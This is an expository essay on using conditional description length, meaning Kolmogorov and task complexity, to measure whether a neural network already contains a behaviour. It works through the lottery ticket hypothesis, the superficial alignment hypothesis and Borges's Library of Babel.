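# Conditional description length as a test of whether a behaviour is already present in a neural network

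## The claim that a network already contains a behaviour, and the terms needed to test it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, from thousands in a small network to many billions in a language model. Researchers often say that a network "already contains" some ability, meaning that later training did not put the ability there. Some say this even of untrained networks. Conditional description length is a way to make this claim measurable.

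The test compares the lengths of two specifications of a behaviour. The first must be complete enough for a fixed decoding procedure to reproduce the behaviour, and the second is written for a decoder that also has a copy of the network. If the copy makes the specification far shorter, most of what the behaviour requires was in the network. If the length barely changes, the network contributed almost nothing, even if someone could extract the behaviour from it given enough instructions. "Behaviour" here means what a network does over a range of inputs. It can be an exact function, output by output, or a stated score on a task, such as solving 90% of a set of arithmetic problems.

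### Networks before and after training

A network's adjustable values are its weights. The network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes a simple function of the total to later neurons. Before training, software sets the weights to random values (random initialisation), and a network in this state is called a random network. Training, usually by stochastic gradient descent, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

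Developers train large language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous amount of raw text. The model at the end of this stage is called a pretrained model. Post-training is all later training, whether on instructions with good answers, on human preferences between answers, or on particular tasks.

### Two claims of presence

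Setting some of a network's weights to zero leaves a subnetwork, and the list of which weights to keep is called a mask. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) proposed that a large, untrained network with random weights contains a subnetwork that can be trained alone, from its initial weights, to match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps than the full network needs. Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

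"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" finds winning tickets by training a network, deleting the weights that end up smallest, resetting the remaining weights to their original random values, and training them again. On handwritten digits, with a network of 266,000 weights, a ticket with about a fifth of the weights reached its lowest validation error 38% earlier than the full network. It also reached its lowest error 2.51 times faster than the same connections with fresh random values, so the original starting values matter as well as the pattern of connections.

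The starting values, though, provide only a readiness to learn. No untrained subnetwork in this experiment recognises digits, and the mask itself comes from a network that has already learned to. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review post, quotes and discusses a summary of the stronger, popular version of the idea, in which the random network has a subnetwork that is already decent at the task, and training reinforces it while damping the others. Frankle and Carbin's experiments don't imply that. Frankle and Carbin did suggest that ordinary training finds and trains a well-initialised subset of the weights, but they labelled this an untested conjecture. According to the same review, in some follow-up work they had to reset the surviving weights to their values from 1% to 7% of the way through training, so in those cases even the readiness to learn took some training to appear.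 Other groups have since found masks under which untrained weights perform well. This result is much closer to the popular version, but how strongly it supports that version depends on how much information goes into the mask.

The other claim, about language models, is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities" come almost entirely from pretraining, and that alignment, their word for the later training, teaches the model which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

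They tested this by taking a pretrained model with 65 billion weights and training it on 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers, about 750,000 tokens in total, without reinforcement learning. Crowd workers then compared its answers to 300 test prompts with those of other systems, and rated them equal to or better than those of the April 2023 version of GPT-4 in 43% of cases. The training set contained no dialogues, yet the model could hold a coherent conversation over several turns, and adding just 30 hand-written dialogues made it much better at doing so.

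A thousand examples seem too few to teach a model trip planning and alternate history from nothing, so it's reasonable to infer that pretraining supplied most of the ability. But the inference is loose, because ratings of this kind reward style as well as competence, and the experiment doesn't establish what counts as "knowledge" or how few examples would be few enough to support the inference.

This loose wording led supporters and critics of the hypothesis to argue partly about different things, as Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Supporters variously cited how few examples a pretrained model needs, how few of its weights have to change, and how much a good prompt achieves with no change to the weights. Critics took "knowledge" to imply that performance on a task should level off after a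 little further training, found that on many tasks it doesn't, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Both sets of observations can be correct, because a little training may bring a model to a good score while a very good score takes much more. The original wording doesn't specify which score to look at.

### What "contains" could mean

Part of the trouble is that "contains" covers at least three different situations. For example, someone might claim that a network that processes photographs contains a dog detector.

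The strictest reading of the claim is that a single neuron already responds to dogs and little else. Anyone who knew which neuron it was could read the answer from its activation without changing the network.

A weaker reading is that some subset of the weights would detect dogs if all the others were set to zero. This can be true even when no neuron in the intact network responds to dogs. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains that each neuron's output combines the outputs of all the subnetworks that include it, generally an exponentially large number, so the output of a good subnetwork is not separately visible. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* recounts John Wentworth's argument that removing the other weights changes what the remaining neurons compute, and is therefore a large part of building the detector. He also doubts that gradient descent would reliably find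 such a subnetwork, since nothing in it correlates with dogs before the removal. Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis is weaker still, because their subnetwork needs training even after it is isolated.

When people say that a language model already contains a behaviour, they usually mean that a short instruction can bring it out. The user adds text to the input without removing or changing any weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite work by Lin and colleagues in which a carefully designed prompt was enough to make a pretrained model follow instructions.

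I don't think there is much to gain from arguing over which of these deserves the word.

Finding a behaviour in a network requires information from outside it, such as the position of a neuron, a mask or a prompt, and it is useful to know how much. A neuron's position is a single number, while a mask is a yes or no for every weight. We need a common unit to compare these amounts with each other and with the information needed to specify a dog detector from scratch.

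### Bits and codes

Description length is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) introduces codes through a sender and a receiver who agree in advance on which strings of bits stand for which items. The simplest code gives every item a string of the same length. Picking one item out of M then takes log₂ M bits, rounded up, so it takes 5 bits to pick one of the 32 symbols on a teletype and 20 bits to pick one neuron out of a million. The bits that pick an item out of a collection are called the item's address.

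If some messages are more common than others, giving them shorter code words can reduce the average length. Suppose four messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and their code words are 0, 10, 110 and 111. No code word is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where one ends. A message takes 1.75 bits on average, compared with 2 bits if all the code words have equal length.

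Any such code can have only a few short code words, because the values of 2^(−L), where L is the length of each word in bits, can't add up to more than 1 (the Kraft inequality). The average length is shortest when 2^(−L) equals the outcome's probability p, which makes L equal to −log₂ p, up to rounding. An outcome with probability 1/2 gets a one-bit code word, and a one-in-a-million outcome gets one of about 20 bits. Conversely, anything that assigns probabilities can serve as a code. A language model is therefore a code for text, since it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

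### Shortest programs

Code lengths of this kind depend on a probability distribution, and many objects have no obvious one. Kolmogorov's examples, which Grünwald and Vitányi quote, were a novel and the translation of a novel relative to the original. He proposed using a computer program as the description instead. The program runs on a fixed general-purpose computer or programming language, called the reference machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine print x and halt.

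A string of a million zeros and the record of a million fair coin flips are both a million bits long. In Python, `print('0'*1000000)` produces the zeros in 18 characters, or 144 bits at 8 bits a character. The shortest program for the coin flips will almost certainly consist of the whole record plus a command to print it, so K(x) for the record is about a million bits.

The conditional version, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when the program can also read y. Let x be the record of the million coin flips. If y is a copy of x, the program only has to print y, so K(x|y) is a few dozen bits. If y is the same record with heads and tails swapped, the program is barely longer. If y is the record of a different million flips, it is almost certainly no help, and K(x|y) stays at about a million bits. The difference K(x) − K(x|y) is the saving. It can be large only if x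 takes a long program to describe from scratch. For the million zeros, the saving is at most about 144 bits, whatever y is.

The choice of reference machine has a limited effect on description length. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that, for any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for a string differ in length by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. This constant is usually negligible for descriptions of a million bits, but may not be for descriptions of a few hundred. No program can find the shortest program for every string, so in practice researchers use the shortest descriptions they have found.

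### How rare short descriptions are

A large saving is significant because few strings allow one. There are 2^n strings of n bits. A program that shortens one of them by more than k bits must have fewer than n − k bits. Only 2^(n−k) − 1 programs are that short, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in 2^k can be shortened by more than k bits, a result that *An incompressibility theorem for automatic complexity* (2019) credits to Solomonoff and Kolmogorov. For k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million.

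The same counting argument applies when the decoder holds a fixed object y, because having y does not increase the number of short programs. *Two heads are better than two tapes* notes that most strings are nearly incompressible relative to any given y. So for any given network, only a tiny fraction of long strings have short descriptions when the decoder holds that network.

Grünwald stresses that the code must be fixed before the data come in. Someone who has already seen the coin flips can always invent a code in which the single digit 1 stands for that exact record. Similarly, a decoder with the behaviour built into it would make any network appear to need only a one-bit prompt. The decoder must therefore be the same with and without the network, and must not be tailored to the behaviour being tested.

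Vergara-Browne and colleagues apply the idea to tasks. They define the information a model contains about a task as how much shorter the shortest program that reaches a given score becomes when it can use the model's weights. More generally, by this test, a behaviour is present in a network to the extent that its shortest description is many bits shorter when the decoder has the network's weights than when it does not.

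## The Library of Babel: why existence alone carries no information

Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 short story *The Library of Babel* describes a universe of hexagonal rooms full of books. Each book has 410 pages, with 40 lines per page and about 80 characters per line. The books use only 25 symbols (22 letters, the comma, the period and the space). One librarian works out that the shelves contain every combination of symbols that fits this format. The Library therefore includes a true account of each reader's death and a faithful catalogue of all its books.

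The librarians are overjoyed at first, because the answer to every question exists on some shelf. After centuries of searching, they no longer expect to find anything, and the narrator remarks that a man's chance of finding the book about himself "can be computed as zero". People who say that a large network contains a behaviour because some selection of its parts would produce it may be in the same position. If there are enough possible selections, the claim is true of every behaviour, and it leaves out how much information is needed to specify the right selection.

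### The length of an address

A book has 410 × 40 × 80 = 1,312,000 characters. With 25 choices for each character, there are 25^1,312,000 possible books, or about 10^1,834,097. Picking one of them takes 1,312,000 × log₂ 25 bits, which is about 6.09 million bits, or 762 kilobytes.

Writing out the text of an average book takes the same number of bits, since each character takes log₂ 25, or about 4.64 bits. If the books stood in alphabetical order, a book's address would be its text, read as a number in base 25. Another order would change the addresses but not how many there are, so they couldn't be noticeably shorter on average. The layout of the rooms doesn't help much either. Each room has 20 shelves of 35 books, so finding a book within its room takes fewer than 10 bits, and the rest of the address specifies the room.

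In the story, someone proposes to find book A by first consulting a book B that gives A's position, to find B by consulting a book C, and so on. But a typical address is 6.09 million bits long, which is exactly as much as a book can hold, so B would contain A's address and nothing else. Every possible A has a possible B, so picking the right B takes as much information as picking A directly.

### A simple whole with complicated parts

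The Library as a whole has a very short description. This Python program prints every book in it:

```
from itertools import*
for b in product('abcdefghijklmnopqrstuv ,.',repeat=1312000):print(*b,sep='')
```

The program is 100 characters long, or 800 bits. It would run for far longer than the age of the universe, but as Tegmark noted in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996), algorithmic information depends only on a program's size, not its running time. Jonathan Basile used a short description of this kind to build an online Library of Babel. According to Smithsonian Magazine, he realised that storing the books would take more space than the universe has, so he wrote a program that runs whenever a visitor enters text.

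A typical book in the library has no short description. By the counting argument for short programs, fewer than one book in a million can be produced by a program more than 20 bits shorter than the book's 6.09-million-bit address.

These facts are compatible because the program that prints every book doesn't have to specify which one someone wants. To make it print one particular book and stop, a programmer would have to add that book's number in the sequence, which is 6.09 million bits long for a typical book. Tegmark describes this as information that appears when we restrict our attention to one element of a collection. *The Mathematical Universe* (2007) gives the example of Einstein's equations for a perfect fluid. The equations specify all of their solutions at once, but specifying one generic solution also requires a vast amount of data about its initial state.

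Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic complexity* applies the point to Borges: a program that prints all possible books is much simpler than one that prints only *Romeo and Juliet*. A reader objected that this seems to assume the shortest program for the play finds it among all possible books. That assumption would be wrong, but the comparison doesn't need it. The play repeats many words and uses some far more often than others, so ordinary compression gives a much shorter description than its address among all possible books, though one still much longer than 800 bits.

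Some books can be described in far fewer bits than their addresses take. Borges's narrator mentions one that repeats the letters MCV from the first line to the last. The Python program `print('MCV'*437333+'M')` prints a book of this kind and is 23 characters, or 184 bits, long. The length of an item's address is therefore an upper limit on the length of its shortest description, which can be much shorter for orderly items.

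### Looking things up in π

The digits of π may also be a complete collection. If they behave like random digits, every finite string of digits appears somewhere among them. Nobody has proved this, and *Achieving awful compression with digits of pi* (2024) describes a proof as elusive. A short program can compute the digits, so a sender and receiver could both have them without exchanging anything long. The sender could then try to shorten a message containing a long number by giving the number's position in π instead.

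But the position is usually about as long as the string itself. A particular string of d digits has a 1 in 10^d chance of starting at any given place, so it typically turns up after about 10^d places, and a position of that size takes about d digits to write. The chance that the string appears within the first 10^d places is about 63%. *The Pi-Search Page*, a website that searches π for strings, gives this figure for an 8-digit string in the first 100 million digits. Within the same 100 million digits, the chance is 9.5% for a 9-digit string and about 1% for a 10-digit string. The website also lists a few strings that match their own position, such as 16470, which occurs at position 16,470 after the decimal point.

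*Finding numbers in pi* (2017) checked this on the actual digits of π by cutting them into blocks and recording where each possible block first occurs. Of the 100 two-digit blocks, 10 have a one-digit position, 57 a two-digit position and 33 a three-digit position. Encoding two digits therefore takes 2.23 digits on average. For blocks of three, four and five digits, the averages are 3.352, 4.2611 and about 5.2623, so the scheme lengthens the message slightly in every case.

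Breaking a message into fragments doesn't make the scheme compress it. *Achieving awful compression* presents a working program that covers a message with short matches from the early digits of π. The word "hello" takes 5 bytes as ordinary text. The program needs four matches to cover it, and even if the position and length of each match fit into 16 bits together, the result is 8 bytes. Searching further into π finds longer matches, but their positions also take more bits to store.

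A few strings do come early in the digits of π. Nine 6s in a row start at position 45,681,781, which is an eight-digit address for a nine-digit string. But "nine 6s" is an even shorter description and doesn't involve π.

### Quine's two volumes

In his essay "Universal Library", the philosopher W. V. O. Quine showed that the completeness of such a library is much less impressive than it sounds. He first replaces the alphabet with two symbols, a dot and a dash, which makes texts longer without changing what the library can express. He then shortens the volumes, because a long text can always continue in another volume. If each volume is a strip of 17 symbols, there are only 2^17, or 131,072, of them, and readers can assemble any text by putting strips in order and reusing them. Finally, he cuts the strips down to one symbol each, which leaves a universal library of two volumes, one containing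 a dot and the other a dash.

The table gives the number of bits needed to produce one average book in Borges's format from each collection, using an efficient two-symbol code for the text.

| Collection | Number of items | Bits per pick | Picks needed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All books | 25^1,312,000 | 6.09 million | 1 | 6.09 million bits |
| All single pages | 25^3,200 | 14,860 | 410 | 6.09 million bits |
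| All strips of 17 dots and dashes | 131,072 | 17 | 358,397 | 6.09 million bits |
| One dot and one dash | 2 | 1 | 6.09 million | 6.09 million bits |

As the collection shrinks, each pick takes fewer bits, but the number of picks grows to match. Inframethodology's *The Artifice of Babel*, a commentary on Quine's argument, observes that producing *Hamlet* by combining strips at random would be as easy as finding a reasonably legible copy in the full library. Borges's Library is no more useful for specifying the play than a dot and a dash, which few people would say contain *Hamlet*.

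In an online discussion of the lottery ticket hypothesis, one participant described a neural network with the same property. Every pair of neurons in it has several parallel connections, with weights 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Keeping some connections and deleting the rest can give the pair any total weight, so the right mask can turn this network into any other with the same number of neurons. The participant thought it would be wrong to say that the initial network has anything useful in it, and counting bits supports this view. With 16 parallel connections per pair, the 16 mask entries for that pair are the binary digits of the desired weight, so specifying the mask takes as many bits as specifying the weights of the finished network.

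### Two senses of "no information"

A complete collection contains every possible item, so finding a particular item in it provides no evidence. Borges's narrator observes that his own account already exists on some shelf of the Library, along with its refutation. The usual measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a librarian wonders whether a certain bridge will collapse, and learns that some book in the Library describes its collapse in detail. The probability that such a book exists is 1 whether or not the bridge will collapse, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

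Similarly, suppose a network can produce any possible behaviour when the right mask is applied. Then one mask makes it detect dogs, another makes it overlook every dog, and another makes it label dogs as cats. If we already know this, we learn nothing about how the network will behave or what it is suited to when we hear that the dog-detecting mask exists.

A complete collection also fails to shorten what a sender has to write, which is a separate question from what anyone should believe. A typical book's address is about as long as the book itself. A decoder that lacks the Library can recreate it from the 800-bit program, so having it can't save more than roughly 800 bits on any description. The digits of π have the same limitation, because the program that computes them is short.

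The two senses give the same number for a plain collection. Suppose the collection contains N of T possible items. Telling a receiver who holds the collection that the wanted item is in it narrows the candidates from T to N, which gives the receiver log₂(T/N) bits of information. The receiver then needs an address of log₂ N bits instead of log₂ T, so the address is shorter by the same log₂(T/N) bits. In the complete Library, N equals T and both quantities are zero. If a fire destroyed a random half of the books, learning that a particular book had survived would provide one bit.

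### When existence does inform

On an ordinary shelf of 1,024 average books in Borges's format, each book has a 10-bit address, since 1,024 is 2^10. A receiver who has a copy of the shelf needs only that address to reproduce a book that would otherwise take 6.09 million bits, so having the shelf saves nearly the whole length of the book.

In general, a program that holds a collection of N items can print any item given its log₂ N-bit address and a fixed instruction to look it up. *Average-Case Complexity of Shellsort* states this as a lemma, along with a lower limit on description length that comes from applying the counting argument to the collection. Even when the program holds the collection, at most about one item in a thousand can have a description 10 or more bits shorter than its address.

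To find out whether a collection helps, we compare log₂ N with the length of the item's description from scratch. The collection saves at least that length minus log₂ N, apart from the fixed instruction. If log₂ N is larger, the decoder can ignore the collection and use the description from scratch, so the collection does no harm but may not help.

Doubling a collection adds only one bit to each address, so a library of 33.5 million average books, with 25-bit addresses, is almost as helpful as the shelf. Borges's Library is useless because its size grows exponentially with the length of its books. The possible saving also depends on the item's own description length, and the shelf can save at most 184 bits on the book that repeats MCV. At the other extreme from Borges's Library, Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a source with only two possible messages conveys at most one bit per message,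 however complex the messages are.

The information in the books still has to be specified. Writing out the shelf takes about 780 megabytes, and someone had to write or select its contents. As with any code, whoever makes the comparison must choose the shelf before choosing the book.

The address can be shorter when more than one item is acceptable. If M of the N items are acceptable and they are scattered through the list, the first of them comes after about N/M entries, so its address takes about log₂(N/M) bits. Borges's narrator says that any lost book has "several hundred thousand imperfect facsimiles" that differ in a letter or a comma. There are more than that, because each of the 1,312,000 characters has 24 alternatives, so about 31.5 million books differ from a given one in exactly one character. Accepting any of these shortens the address of 6.09 million bits by about 25 bits. The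 reduction can be much larger for a behaviour specified as a score on a task, since a great many different functions may reach the same score.

### The statue and the stone

Another participant in the same forum discussion recalled a sculptor's saying that the statue is already inside the stone and the sculptor only removes the extra pieces. He agreed that this is technically true, but argued that the carving supplies all the information that distinguishes the statue from a random piece of stone, and that the stone contributes only trivial constraints, such as being larger than the statue. He asked how far the idea that a network is "already there" before training is the same kind of claim.

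The reply was that the starting material can matter a great deal. If training does amount to starting with many models and removing the bad ones, then the success of neural networks implies that the starting set was special. Most models that fit the training data would do badly on new data unless the starting set already favoured models that generalise well, such as simple ones.

Suppose someone has the first 409 pages of a book in Borges's Library and discards every volume that doesn't begin with them. The remaining volumes include every possible last page exactly once, so the first 409 pages provide no information about page 410, which still takes the full 14,860 bits to specify. Similarly, suppose a starting set contains every possible rule for labelling photographs, each exactly once. After removing the rules that disagree with the training examples, half of those left will label any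 new photograph a dog and half won't. A method that picked one of the remaining rules at random would do no better than chance on new photographs.

Real networks do much better than chance, so something must favour the rules that generalise. On the reply's assumption that training only removes models, this preference lies in the starting set. It could also lie in how training chooses among the models that fit the data, in which case training would explain more of the generalisation.

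If some behaviours are more common than others in the starting set, counting its distinct members overstates the length of an address. Specifying a behaviour that accounts for a share p of the set takes only about −log₂ p bits, as for any outcome of probability p. If one in a thousand members recognises dogs, picking out a dog recogniser takes about 10 bits, however large the set is. The subnetworks of a random network are also a very large set, and how much they contribute to a behaviour depends on what share of them produces it.

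## The formal test: comparing two shortest programs

For an exact behaviour, the test needs only Kolmogorov complexity. Let b be a string that lists a behaviour's outputs, such as the correct labels for 10,000 numbered photographs, and let θ be the string of bits that stores a network's weights. Every program under consideration can read the photographs. The saving is

K(b) − K(b|θ).

It can't fall much below zero, because a program that has access to θ can ignore it.

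### The most a network can save

The saving also has an upper limit. Take the shortest program that prints θ, which has K(θ) bits, and the shortest program that prints b when it can read θ, which has K(b|θ) bits. A short piece of extra code can run the first program and pass its output to the second. Together they print b without anyone supplying the network, so the shortest program for b can't be longer than this combination:

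K(b) ≤ K(θ) + K(b|θ) + c.

The constant c is the length of the joining code, which is the same for every b and θ. This assumes self-delimiting programs, the kind used by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. Each such program encodes its own length, so the machine can tell where the first ends and the second begins. Moving K(b|θ) to the left-hand side gives

K(b) − K(b|θ) ≤ K(θ) + c,

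so, up to the constant, a network can't save more bits than its own shortest description contains.

That description may be much shorter than the file of weights. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 112 billion bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compressed a model of this size, Olmo3 7B, with an ordinary zip program, and the file shrank by 20.5%, to about 89 billion bits. The training code, random seed and training data are another description, because they are enough to reproduce the weights if every step is deterministic.

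For an untrained network, this second kind of description is very short. Software normally draws the initial weights from a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. The generator, the seed and the network's layout might take a few thousand bits to describe, however many weights there are. Such a network can't shorten the description of any behaviour by more than those few thousand bits. Weights from a physically random source have a large K(θ), so the limit is high, but they are extremely unlikely to greatly shorten the description of a behaviour chosen in advance.

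The saving is also symmetric. Finzi and colleagues give the identity K(y|x) + K(x) = K(x|y) + K(y), up to a small error, so K(b) − K(b|θ) is about equal to K(θ) − K(θ|b). Knowing the weights can therefore shorten the description of a behaviour by 25,000 bits only if knowing the behaviour would shorten the description of the weights by about the same amount.

### From exact functions to scores

An exact function is a poor way to specify a learned behaviour. If b lists the network's own outputs, including its mistakes, then K(b|θ) is just the length of a command to run the network. Every network passes this test, so passing it shows only that the network produces those outputs.

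If b lists the correct outputs instead, the program has to correct all the network's mistakes. Suppose a network gives the right label, out of ten, for 9,500 of 10,000 photographs. Specifying which 500 it gets wrong takes about 2,860 bits, and picking the right label for each from the other nine takes another 1,585, for a total of about 4,440 bits. With ten million photographs and the same error rate, the corrections would take 4.4 million bits, unless the errors followed a short rule. The network is equally accurate in both cases, and hardly anyone who uses it needs the corrections.

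The amount of information a task requires also depends on how accurately it must be done. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, give the example of telling photographs of airplanes from photographs of fireplaces. A program that counts blue pixels can do this, but not very precisely. Making few errors requires knowing what distinguishes an airplane from a fireplace painted blue.

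Kolmogorov's structure function, which they build on, describes this trade-off. For each program length, it gives the lowest total error that any program of at most that length achieves on a dataset. At first, longer programs capture patterns that many examples share, so the error falls quickly. After that, the only way to reduce the error is to memorise the leftover examples, which adds a full bit to the program for each bit of error removed. If the labels are random, memorising is the only option from the start.

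Vergara-Browne and colleagues include the standard in their definition. In their framework, a task T consists of a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a scoring function that rates each pair of input and output. For grade-school mathematics, one input is "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the scoring function gives 1 for the answer "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. The remaining definitions build on this:

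- The score of a program is its average rating over inputs drawn from the distribution. In the mathematics example, this is the share of problems it solves.
- C(T at δ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ. The program must be self-contained, so it can use only its own code and the input.
- C(T at δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when it can also read the weights θ. For a language model, θ includes the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
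- The information that θ contains about T at δ is C(T at δ) − C(T at δ | θ).
- A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to T if C(T at δ | θ) ≤ b, where b now stands for a budget in bits.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks T of practical interest, C(T at δ) is large but a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to T with a fairly small b and a fairly high δ.

These definitions extend two older ones. Kolmogorov complexity is the special case in which the task has a single, empty input and only one exact string scores 1. Algorithmic rate-distortion theory, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues credit to Vereshchagin and Vitányi, allows approximate answers but still has a single target. For example, it could measure the length of the shortest program that prints a photograph to within a set error. Task complexity also allows error, but averages the score over a distribution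 of inputs. If the distribution is broad enough, a program can't reach a high score by storing a table of answers.

The same argument shows that C(T at δ) is at most K(θ) + C(T at δ | θ) plus a constant, so the upper limit on the saving still holds. Raising δ can't reduce either length, since any program that reaches the higher score also reaches the lower one. But the saving can change a great deal with δ. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that always prints "A" scores about 25% and takes a few dozen bits, so no network can save much at that score. At 90%, the shortest program without a network might be very long.

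### Why one length is not enough

Suppose a 200-bit program makes a network perform some behaviour. The network saves only 50 bits if the shortest program that produces the behaviour without it is 250 bits long, but almost 10 million bits if that program is 10 million bits long. The length of the 200-bit program alone doesn't distinguish these cases.

Behaviours of the first kind are easy to find. The prompt "Repeat this in capital letters:" has 31 characters, or 248 bits at 8 bits each, and a language model will probably follow it. The Python program `print(input().upper())` does the same thing in 22 characters, or 176 bits. Because the program is shorter, the model contributes nothing to the behaviour by this measure, even though the prompt works.

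Achille and colleagues made an earlier attempt to measure how much one task helps with another, using conditional complexity. They start from two datasets and consider the best models of each, where "best" means the best balance between error and complexity at a chosen exchange rate between the two. The distance from the first task to the second is then

the maximum over p₁ of the minimum over p₂ of K(p₂|p₁),

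where p₁ is any simplest best model of the first task and p₂ is any simplest best model of the second. In other words, it is the number of extra bits needed to get from the least helpful solution of the first task to the nearest solution of the second.

This distance is asymmetric by design. Someone with a model that identifies a hundred animals needs few extra bits to build a dog detector, but a dog detector is little help in identifying a hundred animals. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization* treats K(y|x), for strings x and y, as the degree to which y differs from x, and notes that it is not a distance in the usual sense because swapping x and y changes it. Adding the two directions or taking the larger gives a symmetric distance.

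Achille and colleagues prove that their distance from a task to itself is at most a constant, and that going through an intermediate task can't be shorter than going directly by more than a constant. They also show that for large enough samples, the distance from a combined task to one of its parts is almost certainly at most a constant.

The distance between two tasks is only the conditional half of the test. Two tasks could be 200 bits apart because the first contains nearly everything the second needs, or because the second is so simple that no earlier model would help much. A measure of presence therefore also needs the complexity of the second task from scratch. It should also use the actual network, because the distance is the worst case over all the best models of the first task, and a particular network may be much closer to the second task.

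Once both lengths are available, they can be compared by subtraction or by division. The table uses invented numbers.

| Bits without the network | Bits with the network | Difference | Share still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 50% |
| 10,000,000 | 200 | 9,999,800 | 0.002% |

The two measures rank the middle rows in opposite order. The network in the third row supplies about 500 times as many bits as the one in the second, but it leaves half of the behaviour unspecified, while the one in the second row leaves 1%. The difference better measures how much information the network contributes, and K(θ) limits it. The share is closer to what people usually mean by saying a behaviour is "already there".

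I'd report both lengths so that readers can calculate either measure. The share is also unreliable when both lengths are small, because a few dozen bits of incidental code can change it a lot.

Neither measure has a natural cutoff. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask whether a 1,000-bit program that reaches 90% accuracy would count as superficial, and conclude that there doesn't seem to be a principled way to choose. They instead plot the best score they can reach at each program length. Nothing in the mathematics changes abruptly when the share still needed falls from 11% to 9%, so any threshold has to depend on the purpose of the comparison. Someone deciding whether to release a model's weights might care whether an amateur could write the missing part, while someone studying where an ability came from might care about the share.

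### The machine and the baseline

Changing the reference machine can shift a description length by up to a constant, the length of a program that simulates one machine on the other. This constant could easily be thousands of bits. That is a more serious problem here than it is for long strings, because some of the results in this field are only about a kilobyte (roughly 8,000 bits).

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python as the machine and treat all Python libraries as part of it, so a program can call library code to load and run a language model instead of containing that code itself. Even so, the scripts for their methods are between 2,080 and 8,376 bits long, not counting data or trained weights. On a machine with no libraries, each program would also have to contain the code for running the network.

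Suppose this code takes 20,000 bits. In the last row of the table, the length with the network would rise from 200 to 20,200 bits, a hundredfold increase, while the saving would fall by 0.2%, from 9,999,800 to 9,979,800 bits. In the first row, the 20,000 bits would eliminate the saving, because it would be shorter to ignore the network and use the 250-bit program.

If changing the machine changes any length by at most α bits, it changes a saving by at most 2α. A saving of millions of bits will therefore survive any reasonable change of machine, but a claim that a behaviour takes "only 200 bits" means little unless it specifies the machine. Savings that are small compared with 2α are best treated as comparisons on a particular machine. They can still show, for example, that one network needs a shorter prompt than another when the surrounding code is identical.

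The machine must also be sensible. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that someone could abuse their rule by moving all of a program's code into a library, and say they avoid this. A library that includes a trained model would cause a similar problem, since the program "from scratch" could use that model without adding to its own length. The libraries, like the rest of the decoder, must therefore be fixed in advance and be the same on both sides of the comparison.

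We can use a network's initial weights as the baseline instead of an empty machine. Subtracting the length given the trained weights from the length given the initial weights measures what training added. If the initial weights came from a pseudorandom generator, this baseline is almost the same as having no network, because the initial weights can't shorten the program by more than a few thousand bits. If the baseline is a pretrained model, comparing it with the post-trained version measures only what post-training added, which could be close to zero for a behaviour that pretraining had already made easy to specify.

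### Lengths that nobody can compute

Task complexity includes Kolmogorov complexity as a special case, so no general method can compute it either. The length of any program that reaches the desired score is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest one.

The length of the best known program is an upper bound on the length of the shortest one, but the difference between two such bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true saving. Suppose the best known programs are 10 million bits long without a network and 4,000 with it, so the apparent saving is 9,996,000 bits. If the shortest programs are 3,000 and 1,000 bits long, the true saving is 2,000 bits. The error can also go the other way. If the best known programs are 10,000 and 9,500 bits long but the shortest are 9,000 and 100, the apparent saving is 500 bits and the true saving is 8,900.

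To show that a saving is large, we need an upper bound on the length of the shortest program with the network and a lower bound on the length without it. The upper bound is easy to get, since anyone can run a program and check its score. The lower bound is usually impossible to prove. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that every formal system of mathematics has some number L for which the system can't prove that any particular string has complexity above L. They add that L is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines.

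Suppose a formal system could prove, for arbitrarily large L, that some specific string has complexity above L. Then we could write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one of these, and prints the string. The program has to contain the system's axioms, some search code and the number L, which takes only about log₂ L bits to write. For large enough L, the whole program is shorter than L bits. But it prints a string that was proved to have no program that short, which is a contradiction. So nobody will prove that a specific behaviour takes 10 million bits to describe from scratch.

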